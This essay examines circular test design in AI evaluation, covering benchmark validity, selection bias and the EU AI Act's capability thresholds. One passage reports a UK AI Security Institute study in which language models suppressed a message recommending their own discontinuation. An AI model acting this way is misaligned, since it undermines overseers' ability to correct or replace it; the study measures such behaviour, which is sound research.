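# Choosing evaluation populations and capability thresholds for AI models without circular definitions

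## What makes a test circular

An AI evaluation tests what a model can do or how it tends to behave. Most evaluations are benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. Developers use the scores to decide whether a model needs stronger safeguards, and researchers use them to follow progress. Both uses work only if the score depends on the model. A test is circular when the tester's choice of questions, models, comparison group or pass mark already assumes the result the tester claims to discover, so that the score depends on that choice rather than on the model.

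Suppose a tester writes 100 word problems in mathematics and a model solves 80 of them. The tester keeps only the 20 that the model missed, calls them a test of mathematical reasoning, and reports that the model scored zero. That score is accurate, but it would also have been zero if the model had solved 3 of the original 100 problems, or 99. Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark of expert-level questions, used a filter of this general kind with several models.

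### The terms, shown in the example

The tester wanted to know about mathematical reasoning, which is a *construct*, something people can't observe directly and instead infer from indicators such as solved problems. A *criterion* is an observable standard for checking the test, such as the model's accuracy on the exercises in a particular textbook. *Measurement to Meaning* (Salaudeen, Reuel et al., 2025) illustrates the difference with a system that solves problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad, a competition for school pupils. Its success is reasonable evidence that it will also answer linear algebra questions from a textbook, since the techniques overlap. It is much weaker evidence of human-level reasoning, which also requires common sense and adaptability. *Construct validity* is the degree to which a test measures the construct that its makers name. It depends on the claim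 as much as on the questions, so the tester's results can show that this model missed these 20 problems without showing that it lacks mathematical reasoning.

The *evaluation population* is the set of models, tasks or people that a test samples from and that the tester wants to draw a conclusion about. In the example, these were two different sets. The tester sampled from word problems that this model had missed, but announced a result about word problems in general.

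Suppose a school has a rule that a model may mark homework unsupervised once it reasons about mathematics as well as a good sixteen-year-old. That level is a *capability threshold*. To apply the rule, the school needs a *cut score*, say 15 right answers out of 20. According to a testing glossary from the National Academies Press, a single cut score divides the range of scores into passing and failing regions; with two or more, a test can have three or more bands.

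AI developers' safety policies set thresholds at levels of capability that would pose severe risks. According to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a survey by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, most of the policies compare these levels with evaluation results. The *Issue Brief on Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025), published by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, calls capability an indirect proxy for risk. A cut score is in turn an indirect proxy for capability, and the filtered test shows how poor a proxy it can be. A model that reasons better than any sixteen-year-old still scores 0 out of 20 if the 20 questions were selected because it got them wrong.

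### The question to ask of any test

*Circular and unified analysis in network neuroscience* (Rubinov, 2023) defines a circular analysis as one that tests a hypothesis in a way that almost always accepts it, and then accepts the hypothesis because of that test. Although the definition comes from brain research, it applies to tests of any sort. Testers can apply it by asking whether the result could have been different, given how they chose the cases.

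The word "almost" makes circularity a matter of degree, and a tester can often estimate the degree. *Ten common statistical mistakes to watch out for* (Makin and Orban de Xivry, 2019) suggests that a reviewer who suspects circularity ask for a simulation to show that the result does not follow from noise and the selection rule alone. The tester runs the whole procedure, including selection, on random data that contain no effect. If the effect still appears, the procedure produced it. The filtered mathematics test fails this check because a simulated model scores zero whether it guesses at random or gets only one problem in 100 wrong. The selection does not fix a different model's score on the same 20 problems, though they remain an unrepresentative sample.

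Circularity can enter through the definition of the thing tested, through the selection of cases, or through the validation of the yardstick.

### Circular definition

A definition is circular when it contains the property that the test claims to find. If a researcher counts a model as advanced when it scores above 90 on a reasoning test, the finding that advanced models reason well only restates the definition. Real cases are harder to spot because the property often enters the definition through a formula. In *Leveraging Implicit Expert Knowledge for Non-Circular Machine Learning in Sepsis Prediction*, Schamoni, Lindner and colleagues (2019) found this problem in hospital software that predicted sepsis from the same readings that defined it.

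Defining a group by its members' rank on some measure is often harmless. A coach can choose a basketball squad by taking the ten tallest pupils in the school, a rule that picks out ten pupils however short everybody is. The claim becomes circular if the coach then reports, as a finding, that the squad is taller than the rest of the school, because the selection guaranteed that result. That the ten average 190 centimetres, or run faster than other pupils, would be a real finding because it could have been false. A regulator may likewise stipulate that "frontier model" means the five highest scorers on some index. The stipulation may be useful or useless but it cannot be false, and a report that frontier models outscore the others on that index only repeats it.

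The finding about running may also be circular. If the tall pupils are mostly older, and older pupils run faster, the coach may have attributed an effect of age to height. Rubinov calls this a circular analysis of knowledge, in which researchers compare a new hypothesis with a null hypothesis that leaves out known facts, so the new one nearly always wins. The remedy is to include those facts in the comparison, so that the coach compares tall pupils with shorter ones of the same age. Rubinov estimates that the problem has affected more than three thousand studies in network neuroscience over a decade. This is one author's estimate for one field and gives no rate for AI evaluations, but it suggests that trained researchers can miss the problem for years.

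### Circular selection

Selection is circular when researchers use the same data to pick cases and to score them. Neuroscientists call this double dipping. Makin and Orban de Xivry describe a study in which researchers record how often a population of neurons fires before and after some manipulation, and find no significant change overall. The researchers then split the neurons by how active they were at the start, and find that the less active neurons now fire more often and the more active ones less often. Noise alone could produce this pattern, because a neuron that was less active partly by chance will probably be closer to its own average the next time. Statisticians call this regression to the mean.

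The mathematics test has the same defect. If the model's 20 errors were random slips, with a one-in-five chance of a slip on any problem, it would solve about 16 of the same 20 on a second attempt. If the errors marked real gaps in its ability, it would again solve none. The published zero is the same in both cases, so readers cannot use it to tell slips from gaps.

In *Propensity Inference*, Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues (2026) at the UK AI Security Institute ran into this problem. They studied what leads language models to act in ways people would not approve of, such as suppressing a message that recommends discontinuing the model. Their first scenarios typically produced no such behaviour, so they altered the scenarios until some appeared.

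They describe where this can lead. A researcher builds a scenario in which the model faces discontinuation, sees no bad behaviour, and keeps rewriting the scenario until the model misbehaves. The researcher then removes the threat, and the misbehaviour declines. Some decline should be expected anyway from regression to the mean, because the researcher tuned every other detail with the threat in place, so the result does not show that the model was trying to preserve itself.

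Järviniemi and colleagues guarded against this by testing each alteration on randomly chosen models and on random combinations of the factors they meant to study, with and without the threat. They kept changes that raised the average rate of misbehaviour across the combinations. The rate still depends heavily on this tuning, which is one reason to distrust it as an estimate of how often models misbehave in ordinary use. The difference between threat and no threat is more reliable, because the researchers did not tune the scenarios to just one of those conditions.

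The usual repair is to fix the selection rule in advance, or to select on one set of data and score on another. Some methodologists go further and hold that a researcher may use data only once when testing a hypothesis. *The case for formal methodology in scientific reform* rejects that rule as too general, and Makin and Orban de Xivry also allow selection if the result is statistically independent of the selection rule when no real effect exists. For example, a tester who drops misprinted questions without looking at the model's answers is selecting data, but this doesn't predetermine the score.

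### Circular validation

A yardstick can also vouch for itself. Schamoni and colleagues explain how with an example from the philosopher Wolfgang Stegmüller. Two people sit on a seesaw and it balances. By the law of the balance, weight times distance from the pivot is then the same on both sides. In general form, for people *a*₁ to *a*ₙ with weights *g* and distances *d*, counting distances on one side as negative:

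Σ *d*(*a*ᵢ) × *g*(*a*ᵢ) = 0

To check that a seesaw obeys the law of the balance, people need to measure distances and weights. They can measure the distances with a tape measure, but suppose they can weigh people only with a beam balance. A beam balance is a kind of seesaw, and people trust it because it obeys the same law. So they must assume that the law holds for the beam balance in order to confirm that it holds for the seesaw.

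How much circularity damages the test depends on the kind of scale. An equal-armed balance assumes only that equal weights at equal distances balance. *How to introduce physical quantities physically* (2015) describes how an experimenter with no theory of levers could arrive at such a balance by collecting bars that behave consistently. Weights measured on it could still expose a false law of the lever, provided the people on the seesaw sat at unequal distances from the pivot.

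A steelyard, by contrast, makes the test circular. It has a counterweight that slides along a marked arm, and the user calculates the weight from the distance by applying the law itself. Suppose the law is false and balance depends on the *square* of the distance. A child of 40 kilograms sitting 3 metres from the pivot then balances an adult of 90 kilograms at 2 metres, since 40 × 9 and 90 × 4 both make 360. Each person is then weighed on a steelyard with a 10-kilogram counterweight, hanging one unit from the pivot. The counterweight balances the child at 2 units, because 10 × 4 is 40, but the user trusts the law, multiplies 10 by 2 and records 20 kilograms. It balances the adult at 3 units, and the user records 30 kilograms. These recorded weights fit the false law exactly when applied to the seesaw, since 20 × 3 and 30 × 2 both make 60. A second steelyard of the same design would give the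 same readings, so their agreement would add no evidence.

Measuring weight with a spring scale avoids the circularity. *Newton's second law* (2015) shows that the extension of a standard spring can serve as a unit of weight, without a balance. In the imaginary world, a spring scale would put the child at 40 and the adult at 90. The products would be 120 and 180, so the test would correctly show that the law is false there. This method still relies on assumptions about how springs stretch, but it doesn't assume the law of the balance.

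Some philosophers doubt that we can eliminate such circles entirely. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Measurement in Science* gives the example of using a mercury thermometer to test whether objects expand when heated, when the thermometer itself works because mercury expands. A constant-volume gas thermometer avoids this circle because it works on a different principle. But choosing the first temperature standard is harder, because no theory of temperature could settle which thermometer was right until someone had chosen one. Hasok Chang and Bas van Fraassen answer that scientists improved the concept and the instruments together, in rounds, and that this kind of circle is not vicious.

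It seems reasonable for an AI test to rest on assumptions, since even thermometers do, as long as the claim being tested is not one of them. A benchmark fails this standard if its makers validate it by showing that it agrees with an older benchmark built from the same questions.

### Contamination and Goodhart's law

Contamination means that test questions or their answers have got into the model's training data. *Benchmarking is Broken* (2025) describes how public datasets get into training data, by accident or on purpose, so that a model can memorise the test items. *Measuring the Machine* (2026) retells an early and extreme case in which OpenAI's GPT-4 scored perfectly on coding problems that overlapped with its training data and close to zero once testers removed the overlap. Writing new questions of the same kind fixes contamination, but it doesn't fix a circular test if the tester chooses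 the questions by the same rule. The tester with the 100 word problems could write a hundred new ones every week that no model had seen and still report zero every time.

A circular test is faulty from the start, whether or not anyone trains a model to pass it. Goodhart's law describes a different problem, in which a measure stops tracking its target once people optimise for it. For example, if a school drills its pupils on last year's exam, their marks can rise faster than their knowledge, though the exam may have been a sound measure before the drilling.

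Kalaitzidis (2026), in *The Evaluation Trap*, distinguishes circularity from both contamination and Goodhart's law, but uses the word more broadly. Goodhart's law assumes that the target stays fixed while the measure drifts away from it. Kalaitzidis argues that in AI the target moves too, because developers build systems to do well on benchmarks and the field gradually comes to define the capability as what the benchmarks can detect. The paper supports this with a detailed audit of one proposal for systems that learn autonomously, which makes the mechanism plausible but doesn't establish how common it is. Where it does happen, the field ends up with an unwritten circular definition, such as "reasoning" meaning a high score on reasoning tests.

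## Defining the capability before choosing the test

The name of a capability can come to mean "whatever this benchmark measures" without anyone deciding that it should. A researcher who wants to study mathematical reasoning tests models on a well-known set of word problems and reports the score as "mathematical reasoning". Later papers copy the label. After a few years, people cite the score to show how well a model reasons and forget what else the term once covered. According to *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026), researchers often report benchmark results as if they were the same as general capabilities.

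Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Generative AI Systems is a Social Science Measurement Challenge*, divide measurement into four levels, from top to bottom: the background concept, which is the loose mix of meanings that people attach to a word like "reasoning"; an explicit definition; the instrument, which here is the benchmark; and the individual measurements. They observe that machine learning researchers appear to go straight from the background concept to the instrument, skipping the explicit definition.

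Unless testers define a capability independently of the test, they can't find out that they picked the wrong test. Suppose they define reasoning as working out an answer from the information given, including on unfamiliar kinds of problem. If a model scores 95 on a benchmark of word problems but fails when someone changes the names and numbers, they have evidence that the benchmark is a poor test of reasoning. But if they define reasoning as the benchmark score, the model's reasoning is 95 by definition, and the altered problems must measure something else. A model can still score badly under that definition, but no model's results can show that the benchmark fails to measure reasoning.

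*LLMs are not stochastic parrots* (2026) describes a disagreement of this kind. Models that had done well on standard benchmarks had difficulty with its invented-language tasks. One of them, OLMo-2-32B-Instruct, scores 87.6% on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems. The paper argues that at least some of the benchmarks lack construct validity, because much of what people call reasoning requires abstraction that is sensitive to meaning. Another possible explanation is that the invented-language tasks test something other than reasoning. Readers may reject the paper's premise about reasoning, but without stating it, the paper could not use the new result as evidence against the old benchmarks.

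Some researchers write the measure into the definition on purpose. In *The Master Key Hypothesis* (2026), a model *M* has a capability if

E[ *m*(*M*; *q*, *p*) ] ≥ τ

where *m* is a scoring rule, *q* is a question drawn from some distribution, *p* is a prompt drawn from another, and τ is a baseline. The average score must stay significantly above the baseline and survive small rewordings. This works well enough for studying whether a behaviour carries over from one model to another, which is the paper's subject. But the formula leaves open which questions, which scoring rule and which baseline to use. If the questions are all grade-school word problems, the formula establishes a capability at grade-school word problems, and calling it "mathematical reasoning" adds a claim that the formula doesn't support.

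*Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* (2026) defines a capability as a stable pattern of performance across groups of similar questions. One failed question isn't enough to show a weakness, since the cause may be ambiguous wording or a fault in the software that reads the answer. This report similarly defines a capability as what a model can do under stated conditions, as distinct from its score on one test.

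### The same results under different definitions

The choice of definition can decide whether an AI system is judged to have a capability before anyone tests it. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) examines claims that AI systems have reached artificial general intelligence (AGI). Under a definition based on doing most of the work that an educated adult is paid to do, a proponent can say that AGI has arrived. Under another family of definitions, the same systems are rated "emerging". Each side can accuse the other of changing the criteria. The paper concludes that nobody can judge such a claim in public until its proponent has fixed the definition, the people or systems for comparison, the range of tasks and the rule for declaring success. People may still disagree after that, but they will know which evidence counts.

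Jo and Wilson (2026), in *Position*, produced a similar effect in an experiment. They tested seven open-source language models on eight tasks and estimated the models' skills from the answers in several ways. One analysis assumed a list of skills in which only weak social reasoning could explain poor film recommendations, so those errors lowered the social reasoning estimates. Another added world knowledge as a separate skill that could also explain some of those errors. The social reasoning estimates were then markedly higher, although both analyses used the same answers.

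Jo and Wilson offer this as a proof of concept and don't argue that either analysis is correct. They recommend that evaluators write down what a higher score is supposed to mean and, where feasible, check whether their conclusions hold under other plausible definitions.

### What 445 benchmarks did

*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) provides the fullest evidence on how often benchmark makers skip the definition. The review started with 46,114 papers published from 2018 to 2024 at six leading conferences in machine learning and natural language processing. A keyword search reduced these to 2,189, and a language model reduced them further to 522. From those, 29 expert reviewers kept 445 that introduced a new or substantially modified benchmark. For each paper, a reviewer answered a fixed set of questions about what the benchmark was meant to measure, its tasks, its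 scoring and its makers' claims.

The reviewers found a definition in 78.2% of the papers. Of those definitions, 47.8% were of contested concepts, such as "harmlessness", that have many competing definitions or no clear one. So about 59% of all the papers either gave no definition or defined something contested. These two problems are different, because a paper that picks one meaning of a contested word and states it, as Bean and colleagues encourage, still lets readers know what its scores are meant to measure.

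The figures are less reliable than their decimal places imply. Two reviewers independently read each of 46 randomly chosen papers, and they agreed only 53.7% of the time on the yes-or-no question of whether the paper defined its subject. That is 0.073 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is full agreement. The average over all 30 categorical questions was higher, at 0.524. Many definitions may be so loose that two experts can't agree whether they are there. *When high scores don't mean high intelligence*, an article for general readers by Bean, Hafner and colleagues, says that about half of the papers gave no clear definition, which presumably counts some of the vague ones as missing.

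Many benchmark makers also chose questions because they were readily available, a practice called convenience sampling. In 12.3% of cases they relied on it entirely, and in another 27.0% they did so in part, though agreement between reviewers was poor here too, at 0.122. The share that reused existing material is 38.2% in one passage of the paper and 42.6% in another. Reuse can change what a test measures. Bean and colleagues give the example of AIME, a mathematics exam that pupils sit without calculators. Its setters choose numbers that keep the arithmetic easy, so a benchmark built from it wouldn't predict how well a model handles larger numbers. A maker who starts from the exam ends up defining the capability as mathematics with convenient numbers, probably without noticing.

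In 435 of 453 recorded answers, reviewers judged that a paper's claims fitted its own definition, and they agreed well with each other on this question. This does not show that the benchmarks were valid, because a definition written around a test will always fit the test. Only 53.4% of the papers offered any evidence that the benchmark measured what its makers said it measured.

The review covers conference papers, so it leaves out benchmarks that companies release without formal peer review. It therefore provides little information about the private tests that developers use for safety decisions.

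Bean and colleagues make eight recommendations, starting with the definition. Benchmark makers should state precisely what they are measuring, say what they leave out, and measure any component skills separately. Where no consensus exists, they can mark a boundary by exclusion, for example by stating that repeating memorised answers is not reasoning. The other seven recommendations are to:

- measure only the thing defined, so that a model doesn't fail for getting the answer format wrong
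- choose questions that represent the whole range of the task
- acknowledge the limits of reused data
- prepare for contamination
- use statistics when comparing models
- analyse the errors
- justify the claim that the test measures what it should.

They apply the list to GSM8K and find the benchmark a generally valid test of grade-school mathematics, but they ask for more clarity where people extend the results from "math problems" to "logical reasoning". *A Benchmark for LLM's Understanding of Middle School and High School Science* (2026) avoids extending its results this way by presenting its scores as evidence of observed performance rather than of underlying competence.

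### From one sentence to several claims

Salaudeen and colleagues offer a method for deciding how broad a claim a test result can support. They follow the psychologists Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl in treating a test as valid for some inferences and not for others. A tester therefore separates the claim, the evidence, and the kind of validity needed to connect them.

The tester first asks whether the claim is about a criterion or a construct, and then whether they measured that same thing. If they measured something else, the tester asks whether the evidence supports the claim directly or only through an intermediate construct.

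The answers show where evidence is most needed. Salaudeen and colleagues use four kinds of validity besides construct validity. Content validity is whether the test covers the relevant material, and external validity is whether the result holds in other settings. Criterion validity is whether scores predict the criterion, and consequential validity concerns what happens when people act on the result.

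Someone might claim that "this model reasons at expert level in mathematics" because it solved 15 of 20 olympiad problems. The table compares that claim with two more modest ones based on the same evidence. The last column isn't part of the framework, but it is a quick check for circularity, because if nothing can be entered there for a claim, no result could show that the claim is false.

| Claim | What the tester needs to show | What would count against it |
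|---|---|---|
| The model solves about 75% of olympiad problems | The 20 problems cover the usual range, and the result holds on new ones (content and external validity) | A much lower score on next year's problems |
| The model answers textbook linear algebra questions accurately | Also, olympiad scores predict textbook scores (criterion validity) | Strong olympiad solvers that do badly on the textbook |
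| The model reasons at expert level in mathematics | Also, the scores reflect reasoning, under a stated definition, rather than memory (construct validity) | Failure at something the definition requires, such as spotting a flawed proof |

The terms in the last claim need defining before any test can support or refute it. "Reasons" could mean "finds and checks arguments for statements that are new to it". Under that definition, the evidence has a gap if the tester marked only final answers, because a model can reach a correct answer by a bad argument. "Expert" needs a comparison group, since olympiad problems are written for school pupils and professional mathematicians may spend months on a single question. "In mathematics" needs a list of topics, because skill in algebra may not carry over to geometry.

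With those decisions made, the tester could check that the scores agree with scores on other tests of mathematical reasoning and diverge from scores on tests of recall. Salaudeen and colleagues ask for the same kind of evidence in their own example, GPQA, a set of graduate-level multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. They find it unclear whether a high score comes from scientific reasoning or from specialised knowledge and memorisation.

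They also say that a claim about a construct needs a *nomological network*, a map of how constructs relate to one another and to things people can observe. AI evaluation has no such explicit map, so the sentence about expert reasoning would be hard to support no matter how many benchmarks the model passed.

The method has the advantage of not discarding evidence. Results on twenty olympiad problems can't establish expert reasoning, but they can support a rough estimate of success on olympiad problems. Its weakness is that it doesn't specify how much evidence is enough. Salaudeen and colleagues ask for more evidence when the gap between measurement and claim is wider or the possible harm is greater, and they describe their ratings as subjective.

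### When the definition moves

All of this assumes that "reasoning" keeps its meaning while testers gather their evidence. That assumption may be wrong if Kalaitzidis is right that the target moves along with the benchmarks. He adds that the change is hard to notice from inside the field. When a system that did well on a benchmark later fails elsewhere, engineers treat the failure as a technical problem and respond with more data or more training on the same terms, rather than asking whether the benchmark left out part of the capability.

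His remedy has four steps. The tester states the capability claim, identifies the theory of the capability it assumes, and derives what a system and its surroundings would need for that theory to hold. The tester then checks whether the proposed test can distinguish such a system from one that succeeds by simpler means. A test fails this last step if a system without the required mechanism can pass it, or if the test can't single out a system that has the mechanism.

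In his one audit, Kalaitzidis applies the steps to the proposal for autonomous learning, which Emmanuel Dupoux, Yann LeCun and Jitendra Malik published in 2026:

1. The claim is that such a system would learn from interaction with the world, without people running its training.
2. One of the theories behind the proposal is cybernetics, in which learning means correcting errors in real time through feedback from the environment.
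3. A system that learned in this way would need a live feedback loop, which rules out a model whose internal settings stay fixed after release.
4. The proposed tests count how many attempts a system needs to learn a new task, compared with people, and how many hours of exposure it needs to acquire language at a child's level.

A system might pass such tests without any live feedback because its earlier training covered similar tasks. Kalaitzidis suggests interrupting the feedback to see whether the system's ability to adapt changes. If it doesn't change, the ability didn't depend on the feedback.

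The audit is careful, but the paper includes no experiment. Kalaitzidis says the procedure yields candidate criteria, which others would still have to validate. He also says we should reject the procedure if its criteria fail to separate systems that have the mechanism from systems that merely perform well, or if they do this no better than standard benchmarks. Concretely, a critic would have to show that standard benchmarks predict relevant behaviour in genuinely new conditions at least as well as his criteria do.

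That comparison is a fair test, and the procedure could fail it. Whether the criteria separate the systems is harder to check, because somebody must know independently which systems have the mechanism. If the criteria themselves decide that, they will always appear to work, like the steelyard that confirmed a false law of the balance. Researchers could avoid this by building two systems that differ only in whether the feedback loop is connected. Kalaitzidis also expects independent researchers who follow the steps to reach comparable requirements, but he calls disagreement between them "a finding rather than a defect", so it is unclear how much disagreement would count against the procedure.

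### Whether the mechanism matters

Kalaitzidis wants a test to identify the mechanism behind a performance. The mechanism matters because, according to *From Prompts to Constructs* (2025), language models often fail in ways that people don't, so similar performance is poor evidence of similar inner workings. Testers normally assume that a person who can multiply 23 by 47 can also multiply 24 by 47, but a system that reached the first answer by a different method might not get the second.

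The opposing view defines capability by what a system reliably does. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) cites a definition by the philosophers Harding and Sharadin, on which a system has a capability to do something if and only if it would reliably succeed if it "tried". *Steerability of Instrumental-Convergence Tendencies in LLMs* (2026) likewise defines capability as what a system can do under a stated protocol, arguing that many incompatible accounts of a system's internal workings can fit the same observations.

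Salaudeen and colleagues report a similar view from educational testing, that a test which reliably predicts a useful outcome may be valid for that use even if nobody agrees what construct it measures. Requiring a particular mechanism may also be unfair. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes "anthropocentric bias", the mistake of dismissing a capacity because a system doesn't achieve it in a recognisably human way.

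For many safety decisions, the performance view seems right. If a model reliably guides untrained people through making a dangerous pathogen, its developer needs safeguards whether the model reasons or recombines text it has read. Requiring testers to find the right mechanism first would add a condition irrelevant to the harm. Kalaitzidis's procedure doesn't strictly require this, since he limits it to claims about mechanisms rather than behaviour. He reads "this model learns autonomously" as a claim about mechanism, whereas "this model can guide a novice through making a pathogen" is a claim about behaviour.

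The two views also differ less in practice than they seem to. Interrupting a system's feedback and giving it a task in an invented language are both tests of behaviour. Testers can distinguish two mechanisms by trying a condition under which they lead to different behaviour. If no such condition exists, people making safety decisions have no reason to distinguish the mechanisms.

Testers can't try every condition, so they have to extrapolate. Jo and Wilson accept that success in real use may be the ultimate measure, but argue that an explicit account of the capability still helps people see what a score is predicting. I think such an account matters most when a model fails a test and its developer wants to conclude that the model lacks a dangerous capability.

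Passing a test shows that a model can do the task, at least under the conditions tested. A model that fails might still succeed with different prompts or tools, so the reason for the failure matters a great deal. *Agentic Large Language Models* gives the example of testing whether a base model, which has not been trained to follow instructions, can track a story character's false belief. The model may score zero because it cannot answer in the required format, yet still assign a higher probability to the correct ending of the story than to the wrong one.

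## Which models count as advanced enough to test

Thorough testing is expensive, so regulators and developers reserve it for models judged advanced enough to need it. The obvious way to judge how advanced a model is would be to test it, but that would make the selection circular.

The European Union faces this problem in its AI Act, a law that entered into force in August 2024. Companies that provide general-purpose AI models, which can do a wide range of tasks, have extra duties such as stricter testing if a model poses "systemic risk", roughly a risk of serious harm across society. A model counts as posing this risk if it has "high-impact capabilities". The AI Act Service Desk's *Recital 111*, on a European Commission website, defines these as capabilities at least as great as those of "the most advanced general-purpose AI models".

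### Circular or merely relative

The definition describes one group of capable models by reference to another. Whether that makes it circular depends on how officials identify "the most advanced" models. If they say that these are the models with high-impact capabilities, each term defines the other and nobody can use the definition to classify a model. If they use a separate measure, such as scores on an agreed test, the definition is relative but not circular, like a rule that a basketball squad consists of the ten tallest pupils.

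The Act does not specify how to measure capabilities. According to the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 51*, the evaluation should rest on "appropriate technical tools and methodologies", including benchmarks. The definition is therefore incomplete, but it becomes circular only if someone fills the gap badly. Whoever does so must also decide how many models count as the most advanced, and whether a new model has to match the best of them or only the weakest.

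Lawmakers can reasonably choose a relative definition, but it doesn't measure danger. Some models are always the most advanced, so the definition would pick out a few even if every model were harmless. It can also exclude dangerous models. Suppose ten models can help a novice attack a power grid, and officials then adopt a much better eleventh model as the new standard. The other ten would no longer count as having high-impact capabilities, although they could still help with the attack.

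The recital justifies the rule by claiming that systemic risks result from particularly high capabilities, but ranking the models does not confirm that claim. Vanschoren (2025), in *The Role of AI Safety Benchmarks in Evaluating Systemic Risks*, argues that a model behind the frontier might still help people carry out cyberattacks, and recommends testing for harmful behaviour as well as general capability. But to save money, he would reserve the most rigorous safety tests for models that pass a capability threshold or that a company intends for high-risk uses. A model below the threshold with one dangerous skill and no such intended use could therefore go without those tests.

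### What the compute figure adds and misses

Article 51 of the Act also sets a threshold for training computation. A model whose training took more than 10²⁵ floating point operations counts as having high-impact capabilities unless shown otherwise. A floating point operation is a single step of arithmetic, such as one multiplication, and 10²⁵ is ten trillion trillion of them. The count covers the main training run and later work to improve the model before release, such as fine-tuning.

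Unlike the definition, this figure doesn't depend on other companies' models. A developer only has to add up the operations, and a rival's new release can't push a model back under the line. Developers can also usually forecast the total before they have a finished model to test. The AI Act Service Desk's *Article 52* requires them to notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the condition or learning that they will meet it. Because counting operations doesn't require a benchmark, researchers can check whether models above the line are more capable, and they may find that they aren't.

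The figure is imperfect because it measures computation, which is only one ingredient of capability. Two developers can use the same amount of computation and get different results because one has better data, and a more efficient training method can produce an equally capable model with less. The recital therefore describes computation as one of several relevant approximations of capability.

A fixed threshold also becomes outdated as models advance. In *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, Bertuzzi (2026) wrote in April 2026 that the threshold reflected technology from two and a half years earlier, and that tens of models were expected to pass it in the coming months. That is too many on most readings of "most advanced", so the presumption would cover many more models than the definition it is meant to approximate.

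Under the Act, a provider whose model exceeds the figure but poses no systemic risk can argue for an exemption. The Commission can also designate a model below the figure if it has equivalent capability or impact, either on its own initiative or after an alert from a scientific panel. The Brussels Times' *EU's landmark AI Act imposes sweeping controls on tech giants* reports that this panel has 60 independent experts and has held its first meeting. In its answers to common questions, the AI Act Service Desk adds that a model's autonomy or use of tools can decide a designation.

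Article 51 also requires the Commission to change the number itself when necessary to reflect the state of the art. The number was still 10²⁵ in the text in force on 27 July 2026, after a round of amendments to the Act.

### From four benchmarks to one score

The recital calls for benchmarks to supplement the compute figure. The most detailed plan for doing this comes from Hobbhahn, Hovy and Vanschoren (2025), in *A Proposal to Identify High-Impact Capabilities in General-Purpose AI Models*. They wrote it for the Joint Research Centre, the Commission's science service, which published it as the opinion of outside experts. The procedure has five steps:

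1. Choose several benchmarks that test different general abilities.
2. Run many models on all of them and put the results in a table, with one row for each model and one column for each benchmark.
3. Standardise each column, by subtracting the column's average from every score and dividing by the column's standard deviation, a measure of how spread out the scores are.
4. Use principal component analysis to combine the columns into a single score.
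5. Choose a reference model, and use its score as the cut score.

Principal component analysis replaces several related measurements with fewer numbers. Suppose a teacher measures every pupil's height and arm length and plots each pupil as a dot. Tall pupils tend to have long arms, so the dots form a long, narrow cloud. The teacher draws a line through the middle of the cloud in its longest direction, which is called the first principal component. A pupil's position along that line is one number, roughly "body size", that preserves most of the information in the two measurements. With four benchmark scores per model, the cloud has four dimensions, but the calculation is the same.

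The name "body size" is an interpretation of the calculation's result. If the teacher had measured only left and right feet, the same procedure would have produced a measure of foot size. Hobbhahn and colleagues interpret their first component as "general capabilities" and accept that this depends on the choice of benchmarks. A table with only mathematics benchmarks would not cover the full range of capabilities.

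They demonstrated the method on 33 models and four benchmarks. MMLU-Pro questions have ten answer options each, and GPQA-diamond has science questions that can take an expert more than half an hour. MATH-level-5 is the hardest level of a mathematics problem set, and HumanEval tests programming. The first component accounted for 69% of the variation in the standardised scores.

For each benchmark *i*, let *x* be the model's score, *m* the average, *s* the standard deviation and *p* the weight from the principal component analysis. The combined score is

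Σ *p*ᵢ × (*x*ᵢ − *m*ᵢ) / *s*ᵢ

Putting in the numbers from the table, with benchmark scores written as fractions, gives

Score = 2.60 × *x*₁ + 3.27 × *x*₂ + 2.30 × *x*₃ + 1.98 × *x*₄ − 5.25

where *x*₁ to *x*₄ are the model's scores on MMLU-Pro, GPQA-diamond, MATH-level-5 and HumanEval, in that order.

The constant 5.25 sets the average model in the table at about zero. The four benchmarks have nearly equal weights after their scores are standardised. GPQA-diamond has the largest coefficient in the final formula because the models' scores on it varied least, and dividing by a smaller standard deviation makes each point count for more.

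As an illustration, Hobbhahn and colleagues chose OpenAI's GPT-4o as the reference model, which gives a cut score of 0.99. Suppose a model scores 0.70 on MMLU-Pro, 0.50 on GPQA-diamond, 0.60 on MATH-level-5 and 0.90 on HumanEval. Multiplying each score by its weight gives 1.820, 1.635, 1.380 and 1.782, which add up to 6.617. Subtracting 5.25 leaves 1.37, which is above 0.99, so the model has high-impact capabilities.

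To save money, they also suggest testing in stages and stopping early if a model does badly. For example, a model below 65% on MMLU-Pro would need no further tests. They call the percentages illustrative, but any such rule can conflict with the combined score. A model with 0.64 on MMLU-Pro, 0.65 on GPQA-diamond, 0.75 on MATH-level-5 and 0.92 on HumanEval would score 2.09 by the formula, more than twice the cut score, but would still drop out at the first stage.

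### In one month and out the next

Suppose the regulator later chooses a stronger reference model, with scores of 0.80, 0.65, 0.75 and 0.92. Its products are 2.080, 2.126, 1.725 and 1.822, which add up to 7.753, so the new cut score is 2.50. The invented model's answers haven't changed and it still scores 1.37, but it no longer qualifies.

In the real table, nine of the 33 models qualify with GPT-4o as the reference, including GPT-4o itself, but only two would qualify with o1-preview, an OpenAI model that scored 2.79. Hobbhahn and colleagues note that by July 2025, OpenAI's o1 or Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 would have been a more realistic reference.

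This change follows from the relative definition, not from an error in the arithmetic, and it isn't evidence that the model has become safer. A regulator who cares about a particular danger would need a fixed standard for it, such as those developers have when their safety policies name specific dangerous abilities.

### Where the circle returns

The procedure isn't circular while the formula and cut score stay fixed, because a new model can score on either side of the cut. It becomes circular when the regulator updates the cut score, which Hobbhahn and colleagues recommend doing every six months. The new cut score should fall between the weakest of the models "considered" most advanced and the strongest model outside that group. To set it, the regulator must already know which models are the most advanced, which is what the score was supposed to determine.

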